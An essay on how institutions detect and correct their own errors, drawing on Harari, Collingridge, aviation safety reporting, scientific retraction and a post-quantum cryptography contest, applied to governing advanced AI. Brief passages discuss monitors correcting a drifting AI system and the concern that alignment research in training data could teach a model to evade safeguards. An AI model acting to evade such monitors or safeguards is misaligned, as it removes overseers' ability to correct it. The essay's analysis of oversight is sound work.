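# How institutions correct their own errors, and what advanced AI demands of them

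## What it means for an institution to correct its own errors

Courts, parliaments, companies, churches and scientific journals all make mistakes, but they differ in how readily they find and undo them, partly because of their design. Some have a procedure for changing their own rules, while others rest on the claim that their rules come from a source that cannot err. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the capacity to find and undo one's own mistakes a self-correcting mechanism. It is the central idea of his book *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to artificial intelligence (AI).

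Harari's favourite illustration compares the United States Constitution with the Bible. The Constitution opens with "We the People", and *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"* (Johnson, 2025) quotes his view that a text that acknowledges its human origin gives humans the power to amend it. Harari had made the same comparison earlier in a podcast interview (Fridman, *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*). The Ten Commandments begin with God naming himself as their author and include no procedure for amending them. The tenth takes slavery for granted by forbidding people to covet a neighbour's slaves, and it remains unchanged. The Constitution also permitted slavery, but its framers recognised that they might have made mistakes and included a way to fix them, which later generations used to abolish slavery.

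Comparing the Constitution with scripture makes the Constitution look somewhat easier to correct than it was. Article V requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention requested by two-thirds of the states, to propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. It also barred any amendment against the slave trade before 1808. The people who profited from slavery were strong enough to block the use of this procedure for some three-quarters of a century, and the amendment that ended slavery came only in 1865, at the close of a civil war. Believers also found ways to adapt scripture. Johnson recounts how rabbis built a culture of interpretation to apply a fixed text to a changing world. An amending clause adds a legal way to strike out the rule itself, publicly, when enough people want it gone.

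Science is Harari's other model. In a passage from *Nexus* reproduced in one reader's online notebook, *1 bookmark for 2024-11-14* (2024), he writes that science begins by giving up "the fantasy of infallibility" and that its trademark is scepticism about itself. Churches are his counter-example, but the contrast is again not absolute. Nautilus' *Why It's Good to Be Wrong* points out that Catholic doctrine treats the pope as infallible only within a limited sphere. The Church also sometimes admits mistakes. According to NeuroLogica Blog's *The Truth About Galileo and the Church*, it admitted in 1992 that Galileo was right, 359 years after his trial. Galileo had by then been dead for 350 years, so the correction, even if sincere, came too late to help him.

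### Institutions, feedback and correction

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people act together. Because the roles remain when members leave, an institution can keep making a mistake long after the people who first made it are gone. An error is a decision or rule that does harm or misses its aim. Feedback is information about an action's results that reaches someone who can change the action, so a complaint is not feedback if it reaches only people who have no power to act on it.

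Error correction has four steps: detecting that a decision or rule is doing harm or missing its aim, admitting it, deciding on a change, and carrying the change out. The process can stall at any of them. Astronomers detected the Church's error about Galileo centuries before the Church admitted it. Many Americans admitted that slavery was evil for decades before they had the votes to abolish it. Error correction is strong if it works even when the people who made the error hold power and resist. This requires much more than accurate information, starting with people outside the group responsible who can detect the error and force the institution to address it.

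Harari's own definition is broader. In Big Think's short lecture *Institutions' Role in Governing AI*, he describes a self-correcting mechanism as one that lets a human being, an animal or an institution identify and correct its own mistakes, and he gives the example of a child who learns to walk by falling and trying again. But the child bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Correction is harder in an institution because the person who makes a decision is usually not the one harmed when it goes wrong, and that person's career may depend on never noticing the mistake.

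A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can revise its answer when a user objects or an instruction tells it to check its work, and the second version is often better. This differs from institutional self-correction. The revision ordinarily lasts for one conversation and leaves the trained model unchanged, so the next person who asks may well get the original mistake. The same system produces the first answer and evaluates it, and no office, budget or standing rule depends on the outcome. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, also warns against treating machine learning as self-correction on a larger scale, because if AI were to displace every other source of information, there would be nothing left to check it against.

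Johnson, a technical writer, thinks that Harari underrates how much the software industry already corrects itself. Developers release a product every few weeks, gather complaints and adjust. When OpenAI released ChatGPT 5 without the warmth that some users loved, they protested, and the company restored it in version 5.1. That was a quick and real institutional correction, but the people who noticed the fault were paying customers, whom the company had every reason to please. In Harari's contrasting example, Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar maximised engagement, outrage was engaging, and the military used the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before the atrocities of 2017. None of this counted as an error by the measure the algorithms were maximising. Johnson regards the episode as an outlier from before the AI boom and doubts how much of it can be blamed on the algorithms. That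 may be right, but outliers of that size are a large part of why people want error correction.

### Three kinds of error

A factual mistake is a false belief that an institution acts on, such as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Correcting it requires evidence, someone who is free to present it, and someone who is obliged to listen.

A policy can also fail to achieve the aim its makers set for it. Technical AI safety has a recent example. Caleb Watney recalled in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) that two or three years earlier, most specialists wanted to include research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) in the text from which models first learn, so that the models would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it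 describes. This reversal didn't require anyone to change their values, since the original policy turned out to work against its own aim.

A contested choice is one that some people call an error and others defend, even when they agree about the facts. Watney, who heads public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes that the effort to control nuclear technology sometimes overshot and made nuclear power almost unbuildable for a generation. Someone who cares more about avoiding a reactor accident than about cheap electricity may consider the same history a success. The two could still disagree even if they had perfect data on costs, deaths and emissions, because they could differ over how much of one to trade for another.

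Harari draws much the same line, between questions of truth and questions of desire, in an interview with the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Edwards's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024). He says that institutions of experts who know how to weigh evidence should determine whether the climate is heating and why, and that a popular vote is a poor way to find out. Once the experts report, "the ball goes to the democratic playground." What to do about the climate depends on what people want, and a Nobel laureate's wishes count for no more than those of someone who never finished school.

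A contested choice needs an agreed procedure as well as better information. Information can narrow the disagreement, and sometimes it shows that the disagreement was only about facts. When it doesn't, further measurement won't prove to both sides that the choice was an error, and one side will see the other's correction as a defeat. A rule that both sides accepted before they knew who would win can settle the matter for a time. It should specify who takes part, what majority decides, and when the losers may raise the question again. The chance to raise it again matters most to the losers, since it gives them a reason to comply and wait. Without such a rule, each side undoes the other's work as soon as it has the power. Watney fears this for AI policy, where the next administration may gut an institution built on an idea that belongs too plainly to one faction.

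People disagree about which kind of error they face, and they have motives for getting it wrong. Watney suspects that many quarrels over AI policy are really disagreements about which future is coming, and a government can hedge against that uncertainty. Harari observes that people often wish the truth were different, so a dispute about evidence can hide conflicting interests. A contested choice may also stop being contested. The men who drafted the Constitution in 1787 treated slavery as a matter for bargaining, but almost everyone would now call it a grave wrong. The enslaved had no say in that bargain, and the value of an agreed procedure depends on whose agreement it requires.

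These distinctions also weaken one criticism of Harari. *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a Philosophics blog post, accepts that self-correction is better than the alternative but argues that Harari overrates its speed and success and assumes that an underlying truth is within reach. The criticism about speed is fair, as the history of Article V suggests. The objection about truth applies mainly to factual mistakes. People need a stated aim and an honest record of results to find that a policy has failed by its own standard, and they need a procedure that the losers will respect to settle a contested choice.

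### Why elections are not enough

Harari claims that democracies, unlike dictatorships, keep strong self-correcting mechanisms. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Gardels's interview with him in *Noema*, he explains this by how information flows. A dictatorship is a centralised network in which information flows to one hub and orders flow out. In a democracy, companies, associations and private people make many decisions without asking the centre, and much information never passes through it. On this account, Soviet planners received more information than they could process, and when they chose badly the system had no way to correct them, whereas American voters could replace an official who chose badly. This leaves out much of why the Soviet Union collapsed, but it is a persuasive description of where correction was missing.

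Elections are the clearest example of these mechanisms. Voters give a party power for a limited term, see what it does, and can then try another. The philosopher Karl Popper built his theory of democracy on this power to remove governments. But elections work this way only if governments give power back, and Harari asks what can compel them to. He points to Russia and Venezuela, where people who won power through elections later refused to give it up. A government that controls the courts and the media and suppresses active opposition can easily manipulate election results. Dictators therefore rarely abolish elections, and instead hold them every few years and win by enormous majorities.

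Harari's remedy is to have several separate checks. He told Fridman that the Nazi and Soviet regimes believed in an infallible leader or party, and anyone who believes that has no use for independent courts or newspapers. Liberal democracy assumes that everyone is fallible, including the checks themselves. A single newspaper or court can go badly wrong, so a country needs several, of different kinds. Harari gave Israel, his own country, as an example of too few. He said that whoever commands a majority in parliament there also forms the government, which leaves the Supreme Court as the only real limit on its power, and he accused Benjamin Netanyahu's government of trying to neutralise or take over that court. Netanyahu's supporters would dispute the accusation, but whether or not it is true, relying on one check is risky because anyone who wants to escape all checks needs to capture only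 one institution.

### The pace of AI and the case for small corrections

AI makes it harder for institutions to correct their errors because it advances faster than they usually learn. AI systems already make decisions that people used to make, including those on loans and job applications, as Harari told Gardels. Watney notes that the most capable models now enable new threats in biology and computer security, to which officials must respond. He says researchers at the leading AI companies see a realistic chance that recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, will begin within 12 to 24 months. He takes doubts about this seriously, because much expert skill has never been written down in a form that a model could learn from, and physical experiments take time. But people also had plausible reasons to expect a slowdown one, two and three years ago, and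 almost every relevant measure of AI progress kept rising.

Mistakes do more harm when the institution making them is more powerful. Harari concludes in *Nexus*, in a passage Johnson quotes, that self-correcting mechanisms become more vital as a network becomes more powerful. In the interview with Gardels, he argues that an AI at the centre of a system would still be fallible, and that sooner or later it would make a terrible mistake with no mechanism to correct it. He is responding to some people's hope that AI will make central control workable, because AI benefits from the quantities of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

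The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, rejected the idea of a master plan for dealing with dangerous technology. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) argued that industrial societies had so far absorbed the strains of progress by spreading over more territory. Faster machines had enlarged the area that large undertakings affected but had not much shortened the time they took, because human reactions and habits set the pace. With nuclear weapons, and with the climate control he expected within decades, that area had grown to the size of the Earth, leaving no room to expand.

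Von Neumann then considered the obvious cures. He thought a ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and even military secrecy held for perhaps five years. A ban would have to be lasting and worldwide, yet whoever broke it would benefit. An authority able to enforce it could exist only if nations had already solved the problems it was meant to solve. Abolishing war would be far better, but the revulsion against war after 1918 had not survived the next serious crisis twenty years later. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions." Von Neumann added that new political forms would also be necessary, though nobody could predict them and most first guesses would be wrong. His own guess that energy might be as free as air within a few decades turned out to be wrong.

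Watney takes his title from that phrase and bases his argument on the decades that followed, which produced the International Atomic Energy Agency, the test-ban treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. No one had designed these as a set in advance. He acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes failed, and that at least twice the only one left was a single Soviet officer's judgment. Correcting errors over time helps only those who survive the errors. Von Neumann asked for correct decisions, but Watney expects many to be wrong, so he asks for institutions that can adapt as they learn and keep mistakes "fixable, not permanent". He also allows that some moments may call for decisive action. Harari reaches nearly the same conclusion in Big Think's lecture, where he prefers living institutions, with the best people and technology, to rigid rules laid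 down in advance.

The analogy is weakest on time. Von Neumann could assume that events would move at the speed of human reactions, but AI systems don't need nights, weekends or holidays off, as Harari remarks in the video *Yuval Noah Harari*. By Watney's count, governments took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric nuclear tests and about 25 years to build the rest of their nuclear institutions. He expects them to have far less time with AI, and thinks institutions may have to fit a decade of trial and error into a few years.

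## What strong error correction requires

If institutions have only a few years to learn to govern AI, it matters which part of their error correction is likely to fail. In most organisations, the person who notices a mistake can't undo it, so admitting the mistake usually begins with a report to someone who can. Correction therefore has four steps, each dependent on the one before: detect, report, decide and carry out.

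### The four links

An institution can detect its errors only if people can observe the results. Anyone can see a crack in a bridge, but when a program wrongly refuses one good loan applicant in fifty, nobody can see the error unless somebody records the refusals and finds out what became of the applicants. The institution also needs to state its aim beforehand, because managers who may redefine the aim afterwards can always claim success.

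People need to be able to report errors safely. Those closest to an error often helped to make it, and most will keep quiet if they could lose a job or a licence by speaking up. Legislators pass whistleblower laws for this reason, including recent ones for AI companies. The report also has to reach someone with a duty to answer it.

Someone independent of whoever erred must make the decision, so that the decider's pay and reputation don't depend on the answer. Independence removes the motive to protect oneself, but an independent decider can still get the answer wrong, or reject a sound complaint because the remedy costs too much.

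An institution needs power to carry out a change, whether through money, staff, legal authority or direct control of the system. Without that power, it can only recommend the change, even if its decision is correct.

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, advises designers to "design for correctability, not for correctness" and proposes a related list of requirements for the inside of AI systems. Chai imagines a system as a set of modules that compete for computing resources, much as firms compete in an economy. For human monitors to correct the system when it drifts away from human values, Chai argues, it needs three properties: transparency, sensitivity and responsiveness. Transparency means that monitors can see and interpret how the system divides its resources. Sensitivity means that a drift towards bad behaviour produces signals they can detect. Responsiveness means that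 when they adjust the system, it moves in the intended direction without swinging wildly.

The argument is conceptual, but it applies fairly well to institutions. Transparency and sensitivity correspond to detecting errors, and responsiveness to carrying out the change. Reporting and deciding have no corresponding property, because Chai's human monitors are outside the system and want to fix it. In an institution, the monitors may be the people who made the mistake. Chai acknowledges this danger, citing regulators controlled by the firms they oversee, but none of the three properties guards against it.

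### Testing correction against the people in charge

An institution can have all four links and still correct only the errors that nobody powerful wants to keep. The test of strength is whether the people in charge could protect an error they would like to preserve. They could do so by breaking any one of the four links: hiding the records, punishing the person who reports the error, replacing the decider, or withholding the money for the remedy.

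The benevolent ruler is a hard case for this test. Suppose a queen reads every petition, welcomes bad news, and reverses any policy that someone shows to be harmful. Every link works, perhaps faster than in any parliament, and her subjects may well be better off than their neighbours. By the test, her kingdom's error correction is still weak, because it would end if she changed her mind, fell ill or left the throne to a less patient heir. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free.

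The queen's subjects can't know in advance that she will always listen, and they have no remedy if she doesn't. Even if she always listens, she may be wrong about which complaints have merit, and she judges complaints about that too. In a Big Think lecture, Harari warns against relying on "a charismatic individual, some genius", and says that throughout history people keep returning to institutions. The queen could pass the test by appointing judges she can't dismiss and agreeing to obey them. An auditor she can dismiss at will would add information but wouldn't make error correction any stronger.

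A correction can pass the test and still be wrong. A court that can overrule a government can strike down a good policy as well as a bad one, so the court's own errors need a chain of correction too. Two institutions can avoid the need for an endless series of overseers if each can correct the other on some matters. For example, a legislature can rewrite a statute that judges have misread, and judges can hold the legislature to the constitution.

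### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose each of the four links works 90% of the time. The whole chain then works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66% of the time. About a third of errors go uncorrected, even though every department looks reliable. Making one link perfect raises the chain's success rate only to 73%.

Adding a second chain helps more. If the two chains are fully independent, both fail with probability 0.344 × 0.344 = 0.118, so at least one works about 88% of the time. If both chains lead to the same decider, at least one of the two sets of remaining links works with probability 1 − (1 − 0.729)² = 0.927. The decider must also work, so the overall probability is 0.927 × 0.9 = 0.834, or about 83%. Adding more chains that lead to the same decider can't raise it above 90%.

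The small gap between 88% and 83% can understate the risk, because both figures assume a decider who fails at random, and a decider who is protecting a mistake blocks corrections on purpose. The last column of the table shows the results if one decider lets through only a tenth of the corrections and everything else works as before.

| Arrangement | Every decider works 90% of the time | One decider works 10% of the time |
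|---|---|---|
| One chain | 66% | 7% |
| Two chains, one shared decider | 83% | 9% |
| Two chains, a separate decider for each | 88% | 68% |

With a shared decider the second chain is almost worthless against resistance. With a separate decider it saves most of the corrections.

The 90% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate. Multiplying the links' success rates also assumes that the links fail independently. But a manager who punishes complaints may also control the records and the budget, so several links fail together. This clustering raises the success rate of a single chain, up to 90% if all four links only ever fail at the same time. However, a second chain adds no protection if it fails whenever the first does. Engineers call failures that share a cause common-cause failures.

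### Aviation: good reporting and too little power

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. According to NASA's *ASRS*, which sets out the agency's case for confidential reporting, the United pilots told their company, which warned all its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines.

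The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient. NASA, in its own account, gives the FAA more credit for seeing that pilots wouldn't confess to the body that could punish them. NASA, which could not punish pilots, took over the task in April 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

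Under the terms in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days avoids a fine or a suspended licence, provided that the breach involved no crime or accident and the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. Staff later return the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroy the original report.

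Reports to NASA's system rose from about 400 a month early on to 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total had reached 2,068,784 by the end of that year. NASA's analysts had issued 7,436 safety alerts based on these reports, about one for every 278. After one alert in 2023, an FAA office found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, and promised to correct them. The totals are good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but they aren't a reliable measure of how dangerous flying is because, as NASA acknowledges, voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of what happens.

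ASRS protects people who report problems well, but it has almost no power to act on what they report. NASA states that it has "no direct authority" to correct safety problems and depends on the cooperation of others. Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, defended this arrangement. Any remedy raises questions of cost and feasibility, and he thought a reporting system had to stay out of those disputes to remain credible. He was probably right, but someone else must then supply the last two links. The FAA also pays for ASRS and grants the immunity partly through its own advisory circular, so the pilots' protection depends partly on the agency that their reports may embarrass.

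Accident investigation has the same gap. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that Congress charged with establishing the causes of accidents, as its chair explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). In January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, and it didn't act on recommendations from local air traffic control staff and helicopter operators. The NTSB determined that the probable cause included both the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and its failure to act on those warnings.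 Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* adds that the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations on collision avoidance was a contributing factor.

The board could establish all this against the FAA's interest, which is a real strength, but it could not order the FAA to act. It made 33 recommendations to the agency and judged the responses to 11 unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One recommendation would require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from other aircraft. Homendy said it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The board turned to Congress, and in July it was still asking the two chambers to reconcile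 competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In November a National Academies report called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

The FAA may have good reasons for refusing some of the NTSB's recommendations, since investigators don't pay for the equipment they recommend. Letting the NTSB give orders would also make it a second regulator with its own decisions to defend. Disputed cases need an independent decider. Congress can settle them but has no deadline. A rule requiring a third body to settle each refusal within a few months would solve this and keep the investigators independent.

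### Science: corrections that don't travel

Science has a mixed record of correcting itself, even though it has no ruler who could forbid a correction and Harari treats it as a model of self-correction. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies from leading psychology journals. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, only 36% of the repetitions found one, and the effects were on average half the size of the originals. A failed repetition doesn't prove the original false, because the participants and setting differ and chance plays a part. But this many failures suggest that the ordinary process had let a good deal of weak work stand.

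The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, and by 2021 it had completed 50 experiments from 23 of them. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for others to repeat them without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, those authors gave no useful help or didn't answer. Even if few of them had anything to hide, this is weak error correction, because it lets the people whose work is in question decide whether anyone can check it.

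Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, is slow. Steen, Casadevall and Fang examined 2,047 retracted articles in 2013 and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. The decision often falls to the journal that accepted the paper, which must then admit its own mistake. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between a childhood vaccine and autism in 1998. Most of his co-authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2010.

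Even then, the error may persist in other people's work. Jason Hu, who directs research integrity engagement at the publisher Taylor & Francis, cites a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 after investigators confirmed that its data were false. Eleven years later, Schneider and colleagues found favourable citations of it in more than 100 papers, reviews and other works, almost none of which mentioned the retraction. Nobody has the power to correct all those works, so this last step is largely missing. People also have little incentive to take it, because everyone benefits from a corrected record but, as Hu observes, hardly anybody is rewarded for correcting it.

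Hu argues that errors now spread faster than corrections. Paper mills, businesses that mass-produce dubious research papers, add thousands of suspect articles to the literature every year, and language models repeat false claims without the original uncertainty. The repetition then looks like independent support, which Hu calls synthetic consensus. Publishers make inconsistent use of tools such as the Retraction Watch database and flags on journal websites, and AI models mostly learn nothing from them. Hu discloses taking part in two of the efforts to improve this.

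Hu's examples don't fully support this argument. Hu thinks slow communication used to contain errors, but in the essay's main historical case, a correction spread poorly long before AI. The chemist Justus von Liebig began selling meat extract as a restorative food in 1865. That same year, two scientists climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet and found that fats and carbohydrates had powered their muscles, yet Liebig's mistaken ideas about protein still shaped diets for decades. Hu also doesn't measure errors and corrections over time, so the essay can't show how much worse the problem has become, though the growth of paper mills makes it plausible that it has worsened.

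### Cryptography: an open invitation to attack

Cryptographers can build careers on finding other people's mistakes, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this when it chooses standards. It wanted additional methods for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, that would withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Designers submitted 50 candidates in June 2023. NIST accepted 40 and then kept 14 for a second round. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, invited outsiders on NIST's behalf to break the candidates and find errors in their security proofs. After 18 months of review, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed the nine that advanced, including a compact and fast scheme called HAWK.

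The HAWK scheme relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, whose structure is hard to recover from a disguised description. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could halve the scheme's strength in bits. (A strength of *n* bits means that an attack takes about 2ⁿ steps.) Pulles was on the team that had submitted HAWK. The proof left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry.

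The first dramatic attack on HAWK was a false alarm. On 25 June 2026 Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) published an algorithm that would break HAWK in a feasible time, even at large sizes, if four mathematical assumptions held. They said they had not yet tested the assumptions. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes spending two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts getting AI models to help build the attack. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of dimension 8, and failed in all 51 attempts in dimension 16. Saarinen traced the fault to one of the assumptions and published on 5 July. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the mistake in a revision dated the same day, ten days after publishing the claim.

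The real attack came from the AI company Anthropic. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a usable symmetry after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a practice target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored their strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size.

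Anthropic published its findings on 28 July 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security services, estimates that it came 17 hours after the public announcement. That speed is slightly misleading, because Anthropic had told the designers privately in June, which gave them weeks to check the mathematics.

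All four links were in place. HAWK's designers had published their method for anyone to examine, and attackers could earn a reputation by reporting a flaw. NIST had designed none of the candidates it was judging. It could reject one simply by not choosing it, which was easy in HAWK's case because no system in use depended on it yet. Detection had lagged, since two rounds of expert review missed the flaw, until AI found it.

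But HAWK's designers gave way willingly, so their case doesn't test whether error correction can overcome resistance. 3WISE, a less famous entry, is a better test. Smith-Tone (2023), in *OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported that it fell short of its security targets. Its submitter agreed that it was insecure but preferred to leave it in the contest, hoping that others would learn from studying it. NIST did not include 3WISE among the 14 schemes it kept. The submitter's resistance was mild and the motive generous, but NIST didn't need the submitter's consent to drop the scheme.

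If only a few companies can detect the deepest errors, everyone else depends on their willingness to report them. In this case, Anthropic found the flaw with a model that outsiders could not freely use, and it chose when to publish. Saarinen wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and compares the restrictions on American models to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s.

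### Noise and paralysis

An institution that invites constant challenge may receive more complaints than it can handle. Officials who must answer every complaint have less time for their work, and people can't plan around a decision that anyone can reopen at any time. AI makes this worse by making plausible complaints easy to produce. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. Even real results can take a long time to check. The model took about a week to find Anthropic's second result of July 2026, a faster attack on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. According to Qtonic Quantum, people on NIST's forum were soon asking for common rules on AI-generated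 claims, because there would be more such claims than humans could check.

Part of the reply is that challengers can do more of the work of checking. Cryptography Engineering points out that the HAWK attack was easy to verify, since anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the key. For results that can't be tested by running code, challengers could supply a proof that a computer checks, though an expert must still check that it proves the right statement. Saarinen expects conferences to start requiring such proofs. The false attack on HAWK shows that AI can also make checking faster.

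Complaints about a hospital or a ministry can rarely be checked by running code. Aviation deals with that problem by sorting reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 408 reports per working day in 2023, and its analysts pass on only a small share as urgent alerts. Hearing complaints paralyzes an institution less than stopping work while they are pending. An institution can give everyone the right to be heard but let a decision stand until someone produces evidence of serious harm, and it can refuse to rehear a complaint that brings nothing new. Such rules will sometimes delay an urgent correction, but Chai's warning about systems that swing wildly when adjusted is a reason to accept some delay.

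Whoever sorts complaints can bury an unwelcome one by calling it noise, so the sorters should not work for the people the complaints accuse. ASRS meets this condition at the first reading, when analysts in NASA's programme open a pilot's report about a badly drawn FAA chart.

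## Correcting errors before they become irreversible

Letting a decision stand while people argue about it makes sense if the decision will be as easy to reverse next year as it is today. Decisions about a new technology often become harder to reverse, because people build on the technology, borrow against it and lose the skills it replaced. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, examined this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

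People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they learn about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge observed that this seldom happens. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but people know too little about the harm to justify changing it. They learn about the harm by living with it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the damage, but whole cities depend on cars.

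Societies have successfully controlled some technologies, although Collingridge's dilemma, read literally, makes control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new machines often do harm in old ways. The exhaust from a new engine, for example, obeys chemistry that regulators already understand. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up, but the late intervention was effective. Nuclear power, which Collingridge treated as the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its opponents feared. Engineers gave the plants several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them. The article puts the projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl at about 4,000, and the deaths from coal-fired power in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone.

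The article's list of hard cases gives less reason for optimism about AI. Regulators have struggled with risks that work in unfamiliar ways, that depend on how people respond to a technology, or that come from broad and loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI has all of these features, although some of its dangers are familiar enough, such as flaws in bank software, which are a known hazard whether a person or an AI finds them. Catching up late also works only if the damage is reversible. The article concedes this about pollution, where success depended on nature's ability to recover.

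### Collingridge's remedies

Like Popper, Collingridge assumed that people would always make mistakes, even with better forecasting, so he advised them to prefer corrigible decisions. A decision is corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was wrong, and can then undo it at small cost. He described several overlapping ways to keep decisions corrigible.

One way to keep errors correctable is to keep options open by not relying on a single technology. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' dependence on foreign AI, applies a similar idea to governments. It argues that feedback helps only if practical alternatives still exist when it arrives. A ministry that pays benefits through one company's model may learn that the model is faulty and have nothing to replace it with, unless it has a second supplier or staff who still know how to do the work.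 Croy objects that counting options is pointless because every decision closes some and opens others. Croy argues that people need good options, which they can't identify without some ability to predict.

Collingridge also recommended technologies whose performance is insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice turns out almost as well as the right one would have. A city that overestimates demand for buses can sell some of them, but if it overestimates demand for an underground railway, it can't sell the tunnel. Planners can misjudge how much an error matters because of what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Fearing a shortage, they build enough power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right and nobody finds out whether a smaller system would have served just as well.

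Controllability is how quickly and cheaply people can redirect a technology. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy the control cost, and advised people who can't estimate it to choose options with low fixed costs, since they will lose less if they abandon one. AI systems vary widely in controllability. A company can replace a faulty chatbot with last week's version within hours, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

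Entrenchment makes a technology harder to control over time. Other technologies, jobs and habits grow up around a successful product until changing it means changing them too. Collingridge therefore wanted people to keep examining established technologies as well as new ones. He thought competition could make entrenchment worse, because rivals may all race to perfect the same design and stop exploring others. Experts could also make it worse if they worked for the organisations that had chosen the design. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field in this way, the remedy is to fund critics.

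His last warning was against building in very large units. He studied prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. All came in large units that took a long time to build, tied up a lot of capital and needed specialised infrastructure. Large units save money if the design is right. But a country that builds ten small plants in succession can use what it learns from the first to improve the second, whereas one that builds a single giant plant learns about its mistakes only after spending the whole budget.

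Croy's main criticism applies to all these remedies. Corrigibility costs money, and if nobody could predict air pollution in 1908, nobody could have known how much to spend on being able to correct it. Paying for flexibility may also be a mistake when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy more modestly advises making sure that at least some of the alternatives under development are corrigible. Collingridge had a partial answer, which was that people can judge a system's flexibility from the lead times, unit sizes and fixed costs in its plans. These show how expensive a reversal would be, but not whether anyone will need one, so Croy is right that some prediction is still necessary.

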